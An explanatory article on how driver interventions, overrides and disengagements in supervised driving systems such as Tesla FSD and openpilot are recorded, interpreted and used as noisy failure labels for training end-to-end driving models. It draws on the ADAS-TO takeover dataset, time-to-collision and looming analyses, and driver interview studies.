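# Driver interventions and disengagements as failure signals for improving autonomous driving software

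## Supervised driving software and the driver as a source of feedback

Some cars on sale today can steer, brake and accelerate along a whole route while the person in the driver's seat watches the road and corrects the software where it drives badly. Each correction carries some information about the software, though it is not obvious how much, and developers have begun to train on it. For example, a car might stop at a stop sign and still be waiting three seconds later, although the road is clear in both directions. The driver lightly presses the accelerator and the car moves off. The software stays on throughout and steers the car through the junction.

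The developer can conclude little from that press of the accelerator except that the driver wanted the car to move sooner. The software may have failed to recognise that the road was clear, which would be a fault, or it may have detected a half-hidden cyclist whom the driver had missed. The driver may also have been late, or somebody behind may have honked. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver assistance for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, and some of them switch it off because they are in a hurry or because its behaviour embarrasses them in front of other road users. Drivers could easily press the pedal lightly for the same reasons. The press could even be part of ordinary use. Tesla warns in *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of its owner's manual, that the car may in rare cases not move off properly at a stop sign or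 traffic light, and says that the driver may "assist the system by lightly applying the accelerator".

### Who is driving

The car industry uses a scale from 0 to 5, defined in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), to describe how a person and software divide the work of driving. At Level 0 the person does all the driving. A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system handles both, but at both levels the driver must watch for anything the system does not recognise and step in. From Level 3 upwards the system does the entire driving task while it is on. The person in a Level 3 car need not watch the road but must respond to the system's requests to take over. A Level 4 system needs no such help within the conditions its maker designed it for, such as a city district or motorways, because it can bring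 the car to a safe stop by itself. A Level 5 system is not limited to particular conditions.

Tesla's system is Level 2, as Nordhoff and De Winter classified its earlier version, FSD Beta. Version 15 began to reach customers in November 2026 and still requires the driver to watch the road at all times, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026). PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout on the SAE scale, states that when a driver support feature is on, "you are driving", even with your feet off the pedals.

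Level 2 suits the collection of feedback for two reasons. First, the driver is supposed to watch all the time, so in principle there is a second opinion on every moment of the software's driving. A driver who ignores the road neglects this role but still has it, because SAE International defines the levels by the role that the design assigns to the driver. Second, the driver has full authority. In SAE International's table of roles, the Level 2 driver takes over the whole task "whenever required or desired", and the system disengages immediately. The words "or desired" partly answer the question about the junction. The driver may take over when nothing is wrong, so a takeover alone cannot prove a fault.

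Most of this feedback disappears in a driverless car. A Level 4 passenger does not have to watch the road, and the system may delay handing over control when asked, for instance until it has finished a tight curve. The passenger can still complain, but the developer no longer has someone continuously comparing the software's choices with their own.

SAE International classifies a car with Level 4 software and a test driver as Level 4, even though a person supervises it from the wheel as in a Level 2 car, because the level depends on what the maker intends the finished product to do. For feedback, the more important difference is that test drivers are there to intervene when the car needs it, while customers may intervene just to reach their destination sooner. One company can have all of these arrangements. UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026), citing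 Electrek, describes Tesla robotaxis that run without driver supervision in limited zones and others in the San Francisco Bay Area that carry a safety driver because California requires one, while Tesla's customers continue to supervise their own cars. A single dataset can also include both kinds of supervisor. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used takeover logs from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, where the people at the wheel were "drivers or safety testers".

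### Intervention, override, disengagement, takeover

An *intervention* is any driver input that changes what the software does while it is on, whether or not the software then switches off. An *override* is an intervention that leaves the software on. Pressing the accelerator at the junction is an override. Tesla lists three ways to cancel the software (braking, pressing a scroll button on the steering wheel, and steering by hand), and pressing the accelerator is not one of them.

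A *disengagement* is the software's change from on to off. Either the driver or the software can start one. Tesla's system, for example, disengages when a camera becomes obscured or when the driver keeps ignoring reminders to pay attention. A *takeover* is a disengagement in which the driver assumes manual control. Unless qualified, the word means one that the driver started. If the driver at the junction had lost patience and steered out by hand, that single movement would have been an intervention, a disengagement and a takeover. A driver who opens the door at the kerb after arriving also causes a disengagement, but not a takeover.

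Companies do not use these terms consistently. Tesla's manual distinguishes between using the accelerator to "assist" the system and choosing to "override" it. Yet in a Tesla alert for the simpler cruise control, which Tessie's *APP_w216_driverOverriding* documents, "overriding" means pressing the accelerator, and the car will not brake by itself while the driver does so. The distinction matters because a developer who counts only disengagements will miss the hesitation at the junction.

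### Learning to drive by imitation

Supervised driving software is increasingly an *end-to-end driving model*, a neural network that turns sensor data into a planned path or into controls and that its developers train as one system. The model of Ren and colleagues takes in seven camera views and laser scans and produces 32 candidate paths, each giving a position for every tenth of a second over the next six seconds. Another part of the network picks the path to drive. The model does this ten times a second, so the car drives only the first small piece of each plan before a new one replaces it. With such a model, the hesitation at the junction probably doesn't come from a rule about stop signs that an engineer could correct. To change the behaviour, the developer has to change what the network learns from.

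Most such models learn by *imitation learning*. The developer records an expert driving and adjusts the network until its plans resemble what the expert did. The approach goes back to early end-to-end systems, which, as *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) recounts, already learned to turn images into steering commands this way. Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026), in *RoG-DAgger*, write the quantity that training makes small as

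$$L = \lambda^{\text{geo}} \lVert \hat{a}^{\text{geo}} - a^{\text{geo},*} \rVert_1 + \lambda^{\text{temp}} \lVert \hat{a}^{\text{temp}} - a^{\text{temp},*} \rVert_1$$

Here $\hat{a}$ is the model's plan and $a^{*}$ is the expert's. The first term sums the differences in the shape of the path, the second sums the differences in progress along it, and the two $\lambda$ are weights. The formula does not include collisions or whether the car reaches its destination. The model improves on this objective by planning more like the expert in situations the expert was in.

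That last condition causes trouble once the model drives by itself. Its plans always differ slightly from the expert's, so the car ends up in a slightly different place. The recordings contain fewer examples from there, so the next plan is a little worse, and the errors build up. This is usually called *compounding error*, and Zhong and colleagues credit Ross and Bagnell (2010) with the idea. For example, the car at the stop sign might have stopped a metre short of where people stop, with a worse view into the side road, and no recording shows a person deciding from that spot. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) concludes that a low error on held-out recordings is necessary for good driving but is not sufficient evidence of it.

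*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on ordinary turns at junctions. It tested six published models on 269 turns from three simulators that reconstruct real streets from recorded drives. The tests were *closed-loop*, meaning that the model's own decisions change what it meets next. Given single frames from a human's drive, four of these models had planned turns correctly in 86–95% of cases under a strict rule. When they drove by themselves, the same four passed 9–68% of the turns under a more lenient rule, depending on the model and the simulator. Inside junctions, one model's plan strayed outside a one-metre corridor around the human's path on 2–3% of frames when it started from the human's positions, and on 12% when it drove on from its own.

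Small errors can make a driving model fail. When Gao and colleagues rotated the car by 4° at the entry to a junction, the models failed between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed. This happened only when the rotation was to one side, and which side depended on the model. At 5 metres per second, a car pointing 4° off its line drifts about 35 cm sideways every second if nothing corrects it. On straight road, most of the models steered back after drifting and completed the stretch, so errors do not always compound, though junctions seem to be one of the places where they do.

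Zhong and colleagues found a similar gap in traffic when they compared the training recordings of SimLingo, a camera-based driving model, with its behaviour in simulation. They measured *time to collision*, the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. The model reached far shorter times to collision than its recordings contained, and collisions accounted for roughly 80% of the routes it failed. Careful experts seldom get into near-crashes, so their recordings contain few examples of recovering from one.

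Adding more expert recordings does not fully solve this. As *Lao Siji* (2026) points out, when the model reaches a state the human never visited, the log describes a different position and time, with the surrounding traffic at a different phase. The log therefore does not show what the right action would have been. The developer needs records of situations that the model's own driving led to, along with some indication of what the model should have done there.

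Gao and colleagues have evidence that such records help. They retrained a small part of an open-source lane-keeping model, and its pass rate on turns in one simulator rose from 19% to 51% after training on recorded drives alone, then to 76% after further training in the simulator on the model's own driving. Leaving out the examples taken from states the model itself had reached lowered the pass rate by 9, 14 and 15 percentage points on the three simulators. They also tried artificial mistakes, pushing the car off its line and training the model to return. The model recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, against 14 for a comparison model trained equally long without the new data, but it did no better on the turns it drove by itself. The study tested one model in simulation, without human drivers, so the results may not generalise, but they suggest that it matters whether the mistakes in the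 data are the model's own.

A recording of a takeover on a public road shows how the software drove into a situation unaided and how a person then drove out of it. The cars in Ren and colleagues' study save the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after each takeover, and 11,162 of these one-minute segments remained after filtering.

### The takeover as a noisy label

To learn from these records, the developer would like *failure labels*, which are marks in the data that show when the software drove wrongly and, ideally, what kind of error it made. For the junction, a good label would show when the car should have moved off and identify the error, such as mistaking a parked van for crossing traffic. The driver does not provide such labels. A takeover can stand in for one, but it is noisy, meaning that it is wrong or incomplete too often to be taken literally.

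Drivers sometimes take over even though the software's plan was reasonable, as Ren and colleagues note, and the intervention is then wrongly labelled as a failure. Asking drivers why they took over does not always prevent this. In spring 2026 Tesla introduced a menu on which drivers choose a reason after an intervention, with options such as "Comfort" and "Critical". In Teslarati's *Tesla revises new Intervention Reporting system with Full Self-Driving* (2026), the writer says he sometimes takes over only to back into a parking space for charging, which he could not yet ask the software to do. At the time, the menu required an answer, so he usually chose "Preference" and, by his own account, sent Tesla a complaint he did not have.

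A necessary takeover may also start well after the error, because people need a moment to notice and react, and some wait to see whether the software will correct itself. Ren and colleagues treat the six seconds before a takeover as suspect. At ten plans a second, that window contains sixty plans, and the takeover alone does not identify the bad ones. A model trained to imitate the unedited record can learn to react as late as the driver did.

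Drivers often give no reason for intervening, which makes the intervention *unlabelled feedback*. Faults that the driver tolerates or doesn't notice produce no label either, so an uneventful drive is weak evidence that the software drove well.

Noisy labels can still be useful. Ren and colleagues tested their models on several hundred difficult scenes rebuilt from takeover logs that they had kept out of training. The model already in the cars got through 70.87% of the scenes. Direct imitation of the recorded takeovers raised the rate to 75.30%, and a method that first replaced doubtful stretches of the record with better-rated plans raised it to 81.60%. These percentages may not carry over to the road, because the other vehicles in the scenes replay their recorded movements and do not react to the car. The ranking is what one would expect if takeovers contain useful information but also a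 good deal of error.

Context can remove some of the noise. According to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), version 15 can slow the car for speed cameras, and the driver can cancel the slowdown by pressing the accelerator. If the driver does this twice at the same camera, the car stores the location and no longer slows there. The press has one likely meaning there, unlike at the stop sign, where it has half a dozen possible meanings.

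### From the pedal to the next version

A driver's intervention can improve the software through five steps: action, recording, interpretation, training and measurement. At the junction, the driver acts by pressing the accelerator. The car has to record this, but it may not if only disengagements trigger a recording. A person or a program then has to decide from the record whether the software hesitated without cause, and from what moment. Training on that judgement changes the model's behaviour, for better or worse. If the hesitation was judged needless but there was a cyclist behind the hedge, the model learns to pull out in front of cyclists. Finally, the developer measures whether the new version drives better, often by counting interventions again. Tesla claims that version 15 improved its "critical intervention rate" 25-fold, but has not said what makes an intervention critical or what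 it compared version 15 with.

Errors at one step in this chain carry over to later steps, and the last step may not catch them because it relies on the same drivers as the first. If drivers get used to a car that waits too long at stop signs and stop pressing the accelerator, the number of interventions falls even though the software has not changed.

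## What the car records when a driver acts

When a driver presses the accelerator at a stop sign, that action can improve the software only if the car stores it. Whether the car stores an intervention depends on which control the driver uses, how the software responds to that control, and what the developer has set the car to keep.

### What each control does

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and openpilot respond differently to some of the same controls. Openpilot is comma.ai's open-source Level 2 software, which runs on an add-on device and replaces the factory driver assistance in ordinary cars. The Tesla column below follows Tesla's manual as of May 2026. The openpilot column draws on *Safety*, a page of comma.ai's documentation as of August 2026, and on the company's release notes. The last column gives the trace each input leaves in openpilot-based recordings.

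| Driver's input | Tesla FSD (Supervised) | openpilot | Trace in the recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake pedal | Switches off | Switches off | Pedal signal |
| Accelerator | Stays on | Stays on or switches off, depending on a setting | Pedal signal |
| Steering by hand | Switches off | Not among the guaranteed ways to switch off | Wheel angle and torque |
| Speed controls | Stays on; scrolling changes the speed profile | Stays on; the follow-distance button changes the "driving personality" | Cruise-control state |
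| Cancel button or stalk | Switches off | Switches off | Change from on to off, with no pedal or steering signal |
| Turn signal | Stays on; requests a lane change, or a turn on city streets | Stays on; the driver starts each lane change | Turn-signal state |

The accelerator is the hardest of these to interpret. In an early blog post, *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, comma.ai explained that pressing it always switched openpilot off, although Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise let the driver accelerate with the system on. In June 2022, version 0.8.14 added a setting that lets the driver keep openpilot on when pressing the accelerator. With this setting, the safety code blocks openpilot's own acceleration and braking commands until the driver releases the pedal. Meanwhile, the border of the display turns grey, which according to comma.ai's *Releases* means "engaged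 with human overriding". The press at the junction could therefore be a disengagement in one car and an override in another with the same software, so a developer comparing the two needs to know how each car was set.

When a driver presses the accelerator, the recording may also not show what the software would have done. Like cruise control, Tesla's older lane-keeping feature, Autosteer, leaves braking to the driver while the accelerator is pressed. If the car approaches a parked van during a press, the recording can't show whether the software would have stopped. A developer who searches for the cruise control override alert may also miss short presses, such as one at a stop sign, because according to Tessie, Tesla's cruise control raises that alert only after the driver has pressed for at least ten seconds.

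A brake press in the log is hard to interpret without the software version and the mode the car was in, because the brake does not always do the same thing. In Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, a tap on the brake leaves the system in standby, and the driver can return to the previous speed with a switch. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving can now take over manual driving* reported that FSD version 14.3.9, which Tesla announced in September 2026, can switch itself on during manual driving and steer around an obstacle. Gear Live (2026), relaying another site's account, adds that during such a manoeuvre the accelerator has no effect, the brake only slows the car, and the driver must steer forcefully to end the manoeuvre.

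A driver's lasting complaint about speed can leave very little trace in the data. Tesla's American manual lists five speed profiles, from "Sloth" to "Mad Max", and the car starts each drive in the one the driver chose last. A driver who finds the car too cautious may scroll to another profile once and never touch the control again. In some other markets, Tesla uses a percentage above the speed limit instead, so the same complaint is recorded as a percentage rather than a profile.

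Unless the developer filters them out, a count of changes from on to off will also include disengagements that involve none of these controls, such as when the driver unbuckles the seat belt or automatic emergency braking intervenes.

### How a fleet decides what to keep

Comma.ai's openpilot stores every drive from ignition on to ignition off, in one-minute segments, according to *Logging*. Each segment contains a full log of the messages between the program's parts, with video from two road cameras and one that faces the driver. Openpilot also stores a thinned-out log with low-resolution video, small enough to upload over a slow connection. A developer could find a press of the accelerator in the small version, but might need the full video to see a half-hidden cyclist. According to *openpilot Documentation*, the device uploads driving data by default, and comma.ai uses it to train its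 models. Users can turn this off. Version 0.9.8, from early 2025, added a "Firehose Mode" to maximise uploads of training data (*commaai/openpilot v0.9.8*).

Most driving is uneventful, and storing recordings of all of it from a large fleet costs too much. Developers therefore use *triggers*, conditions that make a car save or send a stretch of driving. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) sorts triggers by what they respond to. Rule-based triggers apply a condition to raw signals, as a crash recorder does when a value passes a threshold. "Software changes from on to off" is one such rule. To catch the press at the junction, the developer would need another, such as "accelerator pressed while the software is on". Semantic triggers respond to the content of the scene, such as a cyclist near a stop sign. Error-based triggers respond to a difference between expected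 and observed behaviour.

Reis and colleagues also describe triggers that score each moment against the data the developer already has. They favour having the car choose what to save as it drives, so that it keeps rare situations and skips near-copies of common ones. This makes sense for training, but it distorts any count based on the saved data. If the car skips the thousandth hesitation at an empty junction because it adds little variety to the dataset, the developer also loses evidence of how often the fault occurs.

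When a trigger fires, the developer also needs a recording of what happened beforehand. The cars in Ren and colleagues' study save the preceding 30 seconds, but some collections keep only ten. If the car chose the wrong lane 20 seconds before the driver took over, a recording that starts ten seconds before the takeover won't include the mistake.

People can also flag moments by hand, as Tesla's customers do with the menu of reasons. Openpilot users can bookmark a segment, which the device then preserves. According to *Mutual Benefit* (2024), safety drivers in test fleets also log failures that had no immediate effect on the driving, such as when the software reports an object that the driver does not see. A system that records only takeovers would miss these failures.

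Tesla's chapter on FSD explains what each control does to the car, but not which of them makes the car send a recording. In *How to give the Mothership good data regarding disengagement?*, a thread on the forum Tesla Motors Club, one owner asks whether to brake for dangerous errors and use the stalk for a change of mind, so that Tesla can tell them apart. The same owner presses the accelerator when FSD hesitates in front of fast traffic, and asks whether that reports anything. Another user replies that Tesla has about 250 triggers, that many disengagements set none of them off, and that pressing a snapshot button does send a recording. These are one user's claims, based partly on the network traffic of that user's own car. When drivers do not know a developer's rules, some will invent their own signals, which the developer will not know how to interpret.

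A fleet can also collect comparisons when nobody intervenes. In *shadow mode*, the software plans in the background while a person drives, and the car compares the plan with what the person does. Reis and colleagues classify this as an error-based trigger. It can produce evidence from drivers who never switch the software on, but much of the ambiguity remains. A user in the forum thread imagines software that calculates 30 mph for a bend that most people take at 40. The software may be too slow, or most people may drive too fast. Shadow mode also doesn't show how a model's errors compound when it drives, because the background plan never moves the car. Tesla's manual doesn't make clear whether the company compares plans in the way that user describes, though it does list "historical data from other Tesla vehicles" among the things FSD uses to choose a speed.

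### The ADAS-TO recordings

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) is the best public source on such records. Its dataset, ADAS-TO, contains 16,446 clips of takeovers by 364 drivers on 2,585 drives, in 99 car models with advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS). The clips come from openpilot devices, some in the Tampa area and others belonging to volunteers. In about a third of the clips, openpilot was driving. In the rest, the car's factory system was driving and the device only recorded. Each clip lasts 20 seconds, with the logged disengagement in the middle, and combines road video with data on the pedals, the steering, the state of the software and the distance to the vehicle ahead.

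Wang and Zhou count every logged change of the system from on to off as a takeover, whether the driver or the system started it. To study takeovers during ordinary lane keeping and car following, they removed clips in which the driver was about to do something else. Simple rules flagged the candidates, and reviewers then watched the video. They assigned 4,192 clips to turns, 3,090 to stops at lights, signs and similar controls, and 2,581 to lane changes, which together make up 60% of the dataset. They set aside another 254 as atypical or too unclear to judge, and 6,206 takeovers remained after the final manual check.

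The filter suits systems that can't turn at a junction or stop for a red light, because their drivers may take over simply to continue the trip. For software like FSD, which attempts both, it would discard many of the takeovers a developer most wants to see, including any at the stop sign.

Reviewers sometimes disagreed even on this coarse sorting. When team members relabelled 325 clips without seeing the first labels, their labels matched the first ones 79.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.53. The reviewers only had to name the visible situation, which is presumably easier than naming the driver's reason.

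The recordings also show that drivers often act slightly before the logged disengagement. Wang and Zhou looked for the first braking or steering in each clip and subtracted its time from the time of disengagement. In 65.6% of the takeovers with either input, the driver had begun before the software switched off. The median lead was 0.08 seconds, less than two frames of the video. This is so short that the order of events depends partly on how each car processes its signals, and it is far too short to account for the delay between a software error and a person's correction. The lead matters mostly for labeling the data, because a developer who treats everything before the disengagement as the software's driving will include a few moments when the driver was already braking or steering.

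This measurement excludes the accelerator because its effect varies between cars. If a driver presses it for three seconds, then brakes and takes over, counting the accelerator would put the start of the takeover three seconds too early in a car that permits overrides. In a car whose software switches off at the first touch of the pedal, the same press would be the takeover. The choice is reasonable, but it leaves the press at the junction out of the timing results. If the software stays on, the press doesn't produce a clip either, because ADAS-TO contains only disengagements.

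### After the driver takes control

Many of the drivers took over while closing on the vehicle ahead, and time to collision often fell further after they did. Wang and Zhou found 2,031 takeovers in which the gap was still shrinking at disengagement. In 78.5% of them, the lowest time to collision in the next five seconds was below the lowest in the previous five. Among all 3,827 takeovers with usable measurements before and after disengagement, the share was 62.5%. In takeovers where the driver braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Because this figure comes from an average curve, it should not be read as a typical reaction time.

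None of this means that the drivers made things worse. If $s$ is the gap, $c$ the closing speed and $b$ the amount by which the driver's car is braking harder than the vehicle ahead, time to collision (TTC) changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{TTC}}{dt} = -1 + \frac{s\,b}{c^2}$$

Time to collision keeps falling until $b$, the car's braking relative to the vehicle ahead, exceeds $c^2/s$, where $c$ is the closing speed and $s$ is the gap. With a gap of 20 metres and a closing speed of 5 metres per second, time to collision is 4 seconds, and it starts to rise only once the car brakes 1.25 m/s² harder than the vehicle ahead. A driver who has just touched the pedal is not yet braking that hard. Wang and Zhou estimate that it took a median of 2.1 seconds for time to collision to recover its earlier level or for the gap to stop closing. The estimate is shaky because in 772 of the 2,031 cases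 the recording lost the vehicle ahead before either happened.

Developers have difficulty judging how serious the software's error was. The lowest time to collision in a clip is an obvious but imperfect measure because it often occurs in the seconds after the takeover, when it depends on the driver's braking as well as on the situation the software created. The recordings also can't show what would have happened if the software had stayed on, since it might have braked half a second later or not at all.

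### How much the signals reveal about the cause

If a record of pedals, speeds and distances can reveal why a driver took over, it should do so when a car is closing on another. Wang and Zhou tested this with *looming*, the closing speed divided by the gap:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\max(c, 0)}{s}$$

Looming is one divided by time to collision while the gap is closing, and zero otherwise. A car closing at 5 metres per second on another 50 metres ahead has a looming of 0.10 per second.

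People also approach other cars quickly and then brake, so high looming alone doesn't show that the software is driving badly. To build a reference for human braking, Wang and Zhou fitted a standard car-following formula to how drivers slowed down in 822 takeovers where the driver kept following the same vehicle for at least five seconds. In the fitted formula, braking is proportional to looming and stronger at higher speeds. Given the real movements of the vehicle ahead, the formula reproduced the gap over five seconds with a median error of 1.34 metres for drivers whose data were not used in the fitting.

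They then applied the formula to the period before the takeover. At each moment they went back one second, let the simulated human drive that second from the car's actual position and speed, and compared the results. *Excess looming* is the amount by which the real looming exceeds the simulated one:

$$D_\Lambda = \max\{0,\ \Lambda_{\text{actual}} - \Lambda_{\text{human}}\}$$

Suppose the simulated human in the example above would have braked a little and now be closing at 4.2 metres per second, with the gap still about 50 metres. The human looming would be 0.084 per second and the excess 0.016. One weakness is that the reference comes from people who had just taken over and may brake harder than they would on a calm drive.

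Disengagements were more likely when excess looming was higher. Wang and Zhou examined 1,887 episodes of closing on another vehicle, 308 of which ended in a disengagement within three seconds. Each additional 0.01 per second of excess looming was associated with about 20% higher odds of disengagement in the next quarter-second, after adjusting for the looming itself, the closing speed and the car's own speed. A disengagement followed in roughly 1.8% of the quarter-seconds in this sample, so 20% higher odds would bring that to about 2.2%. The association also held when they compared episodes from the same drive.

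Excess looming adds very little to a model's ability to pick out individual takeovers. Wang and Zhou measured this with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen moment that led to a disengagement higher than one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Adding excess looming raised their model's AUROC from 0.756 to 0.765, or about nine more correct rankings per thousand pairs. With the alarm set to go off in 5.3% of the comparison episodes, the full model caught 148 of the 308 disengagements.

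A driver is more likely to take over when the car closes in faster than a person would, but about half of the takeovers do not stand out from ordinary approaches. Some of these probably depend on other things in the scene, and some on the driver, who may be nervous or about to leave the motorway. For 12 of the 308 disengagements, the recording contains no brake, accelerator or steering input. Looming also requires a vehicle ahead, so it stays at zero while the car waits at the empty junction.

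Video can show what the logged signals miss. Wang and Zhou reviewed video of 749 takeovers selected for signs of danger, such as very hard braking or a time to collision below 2 seconds. The most common situation was rapid closing on a vehicle ahead, with 323 cases, and another 82 involved a vehicle suddenly cutting in. In 97 of the rapid-closing cases, the vehicle ahead is visible in the video but missing, late or wrong in the logged signals. These cases are about the clearest evidence of a fault that the recordings provide, but the developer still cannot tell whether a sensor failed, the tracking software lost the vehicle, or the factory system detected it correctly but sent a poor signal to the recorder.

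Even when a clip shows danger, the driver may have taken over for another reason. For *Observe Before You Alert* (2026), a study of systems that warn drivers, two of the authors reviewed 285 ADAS-TO clips listed as candidates for critical events and removed 64 in which they judged that the driver had not taken over mainly for safety. Some of these drivers took over for a more comfortable ride, and others because they were entering a construction zone.

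## Why drivers take over

Pedal, speed and video recordings often don't show why a driver took over, so researchers have also asked drivers directly. Drivers say they take over when the software makes a dangerous error, but also when they want to go faster, have arrived, or don't want to wait to see what the car will do.

### What drivers report

Nordhoff and De Winter asked their 103 interviewees why they disengage FSD Beta and Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system for highways, and when the systems disengage by themselves. They used the answers to build a "triadic" model of the driver, the software, and other people (passengers and other road users). The driver and the software monitor each other. Drivers switch the software off because of their own state (tired, in a hurry, keen to drive), because of what the software does or seems about to do, or because the road looks too hard for it. They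 may also take over because a passenger is frightened or a car is waiting behind. The software may switch itself off when the driver is inattentive or goes too fast, or when a camera is covered. Some of these causes are inside the car, so video of the road won't show them.

The interviews are better evidence of which reasons exist than of how common each one is. Nordhoff (2024), in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, sorted the same interviews into 35 reasons and used a program to count how often a keyword for each reason appeared within ten words of a keyword for disengaging. Anticipated failure of the software scored 138, and enjoyment of manual driving scored 17. Embarrassment scored only 2, although the earlier version of the study quotes five drivers who describe it. The interviewees were also volunteers from online Tesla communities, 91% of them men, and they were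 describing old software. One was using version 10.2, and another had never got further than about a kilometre without having to intervene. The frequencies have probably changed more since then than the kinds of reason.

Interviews also rely on memory. Schwager (2026, partly published with colleagues in 2024), in *Optimization and Personalization of Assisted Driving Functions based on Implicit Driver Feedback*, largely avoided this problem by having drivers explain each intervention just after making it. They used Porsche's InnoDrive, a Level 1 system that controls only speed. It keeps to the speed limit, slows for bends and roundabouts, and follows the vehicle ahead, but it does not respond to traffic lights or crossing traffic. The drivers worked in Porsche's driver-assistance department, but none had helped develop InnoDrive. They drove their own commutes for about a week. After each intervention,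 they tapped a phone on the windscreen and said what they had done, where, why, and what the car should have done instead.

The final data cover 17 drivers, 4,334 km and 3,347 interventions, or about one intervention every 100 seconds. In 57% of interventions (53.4% if each driver counts equally), the driver wanted different behaviour in a situation that InnoDrive was built for. Drivers wanted more speed in 86% of these cases, and either pressed the accelerator or raised the set speed.

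This result is easy to misapply to takeovers, because most of the interventions did not switch the system off. Changing the set speed leaves InnoDrive running, and pressing the accelerator only suspends it until the driver lets go. Only the brake and the cancel control switch it off. Schwager's tables imply that drivers used those two controls 981 times, with a very different mix of reasons:

| Reason | All 3,347 interventions | The 981 by brake or cancel control |
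|---|---|---|
| Driver wanted different behaviour | 57% | 17% |
| Situation outside the system's design | 24% | 59% |
| Wrong sensor, road-sign or map data | 12% | 13% |
| Unintentional, unexplained or other | 7% | 11% |

A developer who collects only disengagements from such a system will therefore see few interventions made out of personal preference, but also collecting accelerator presses will add many. The exact proportions would differ for software that also steers and handles junctions.

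### What recordings of everyday driving add

Other researchers have recorded people using these systems in everyday driving and worked out afterwards why they took over. Schwager says that Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2020), in *Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving*, and Gershon and colleagues (2021) both argued that drivers on real roads start more changes of control than the systems do. Most earlier research had studied the system's requests for drivers to take over.

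Gershon and colleagues followed 14 drivers for a month each in Cadillacs with Super Cruise, a hands-free Level 2 system for motorways. In Schwager's summary, the drivers switched to a lower level of automation 2,332 times. In 1,023 cases they dropped from Super Cruise to adaptive cruise control, which manages only speed and distance. They mostly did this by changing lanes themselves or pressing the accelerator. They went straight from Super Cruise to manual driving only 399 times.

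Two annotators sorted those 399 takeovers by driving task. They classed 56.4% as control (a brief reaction to something on the road), 31.6% as strategic (part of a longer plan for the trip), and 11.8% as manoeuvres such as overtaking. Most of the strategic takeovers are poor candidates for a failure label. The control category is harder to use because it includes brief braking both when the car was too close to a lorry and when the driver was merely nervous.

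Urgent-looking takeovers were rare in these older recordings. According to Schwager's summary, Yang and colleagues (2023) grouped 739 takeovers from Super Cruise and Autopilot by how the car moved. Speed and steering barely changed in 467 of them, and only 32 combined hard braking with strong steering. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* drew on 290 highway takeovers by Autopilot drivers, all non-critical. But a calm takeover can correct a serious error if the driver notices it early.

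Some of the reasons in this research are dated. In a 2006 Dutch trial of adaptive cruise control, with 19 drivers over five months, one of the four main reasons for taking over was to adjust speed before a lane change. Drivers should need to do that less often with software that changes lanes by itself. But they still take over for planned manoeuvres, as Wang and Zhou's recent clips show.

### Nine reasons for taking over

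These studies support dividing drivers' reasons for taking over into nine categories. Most of the examples below come from Nordhoff and De Winter's interviews. The last column gives the answer for a developer who knew the driver's reason but nothing else about the scene.

| Reason | Example | Would a failure label be right? |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | The car steers towards a vehicle in the next lane | Usually |
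| Rule or route error | The car enters a bus lane, or turns left where it should go straight on | Yes, though a route error may come from the map |
| Discomfort | The car jerks the steering wheel back and forth before a junction | Usually, as a comfort error |
| Personal taste | The driver wants to accelerate hard away from a traffic light | No |
| Concern for other road users | The car stops at an empty roundabout with another car close behind | Often |
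| Planned manoeuvre or end of trip | The driver backs into their own driveway | No, unless the software should have done it |
| Distrust before a hard situation | The driver switches the software off before turning left across traffic | Unknown |
| Testing | The driver tries a new version where the old one failed | Only if the software made an error during the test |
| Accident | The driver nudges the wheel to prove they are attentive and turns it too far | No |

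Drivers sometimes take over because another vehicle creates a danger. One interviewee did so when a car merged abruptly in front, and others when lorries strayed over the line. The software may have been driving well until then. Labelling such a takeover a software failure would be right only if the software then responded too late or too weakly, and the driver may have taken over before finding out.

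Drivers sometimes take over because they want to break a traffic rule that the software is following. Earlier versions of FSD Beta rolled slowly through stop signs, as many people do, until the American road safety regulator stepped in and Tesla made the car stop fully. Some interviewees complained about the full stops, and one used the software less because of them. If the developer records such a driver's takeover at a stop sign as a failure, it penalises the software for obeying the law. Takeovers to exceed the speed limit raise the same problem.

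It is difficult to tell discomfort from taste using only one driver's reaction. One interviewee takes over in bends that he thinks the car would probably get through safely, because it does not drive the way he does. If only he feels uneasy there, it is a matter of taste, but if most people in the car would, the software is cornering badly. A developer could find out which by looking at what other drivers do in the same bends.

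Concern for other road users can be about what the software does or only about how its driving looks to them. One interviewee said that most of his takeovers were out of concern for how other drivers would feel. If the car creeps forward at a junction and someone with right of way brakes in case it pulls out, the software has communicated badly even if it was not going to pull out. Another interviewee switched FSD Beta off when she saw a woman with a dog on a corner. She thought the car would probably not hit them but might make an embarrassingly bad turn. She acted on both distrust and embarrassment before the car had done anything wrong, and a menu that accepts one reason per takeover cannot record both.

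Drivers who deliberately test the software expose real failures, but not a representative sample of them. Some interviewees tried every update on the same stretches of road, and one approached a stop sign at 45 mph to see whether the car would detect it. The car ran the sign, which should be labeled as a fault. But people who test choose places where they expect trouble and may wait longer than usual before stepping in, so their takeovers are weak evidence of how often the software fails on ordinary trips.

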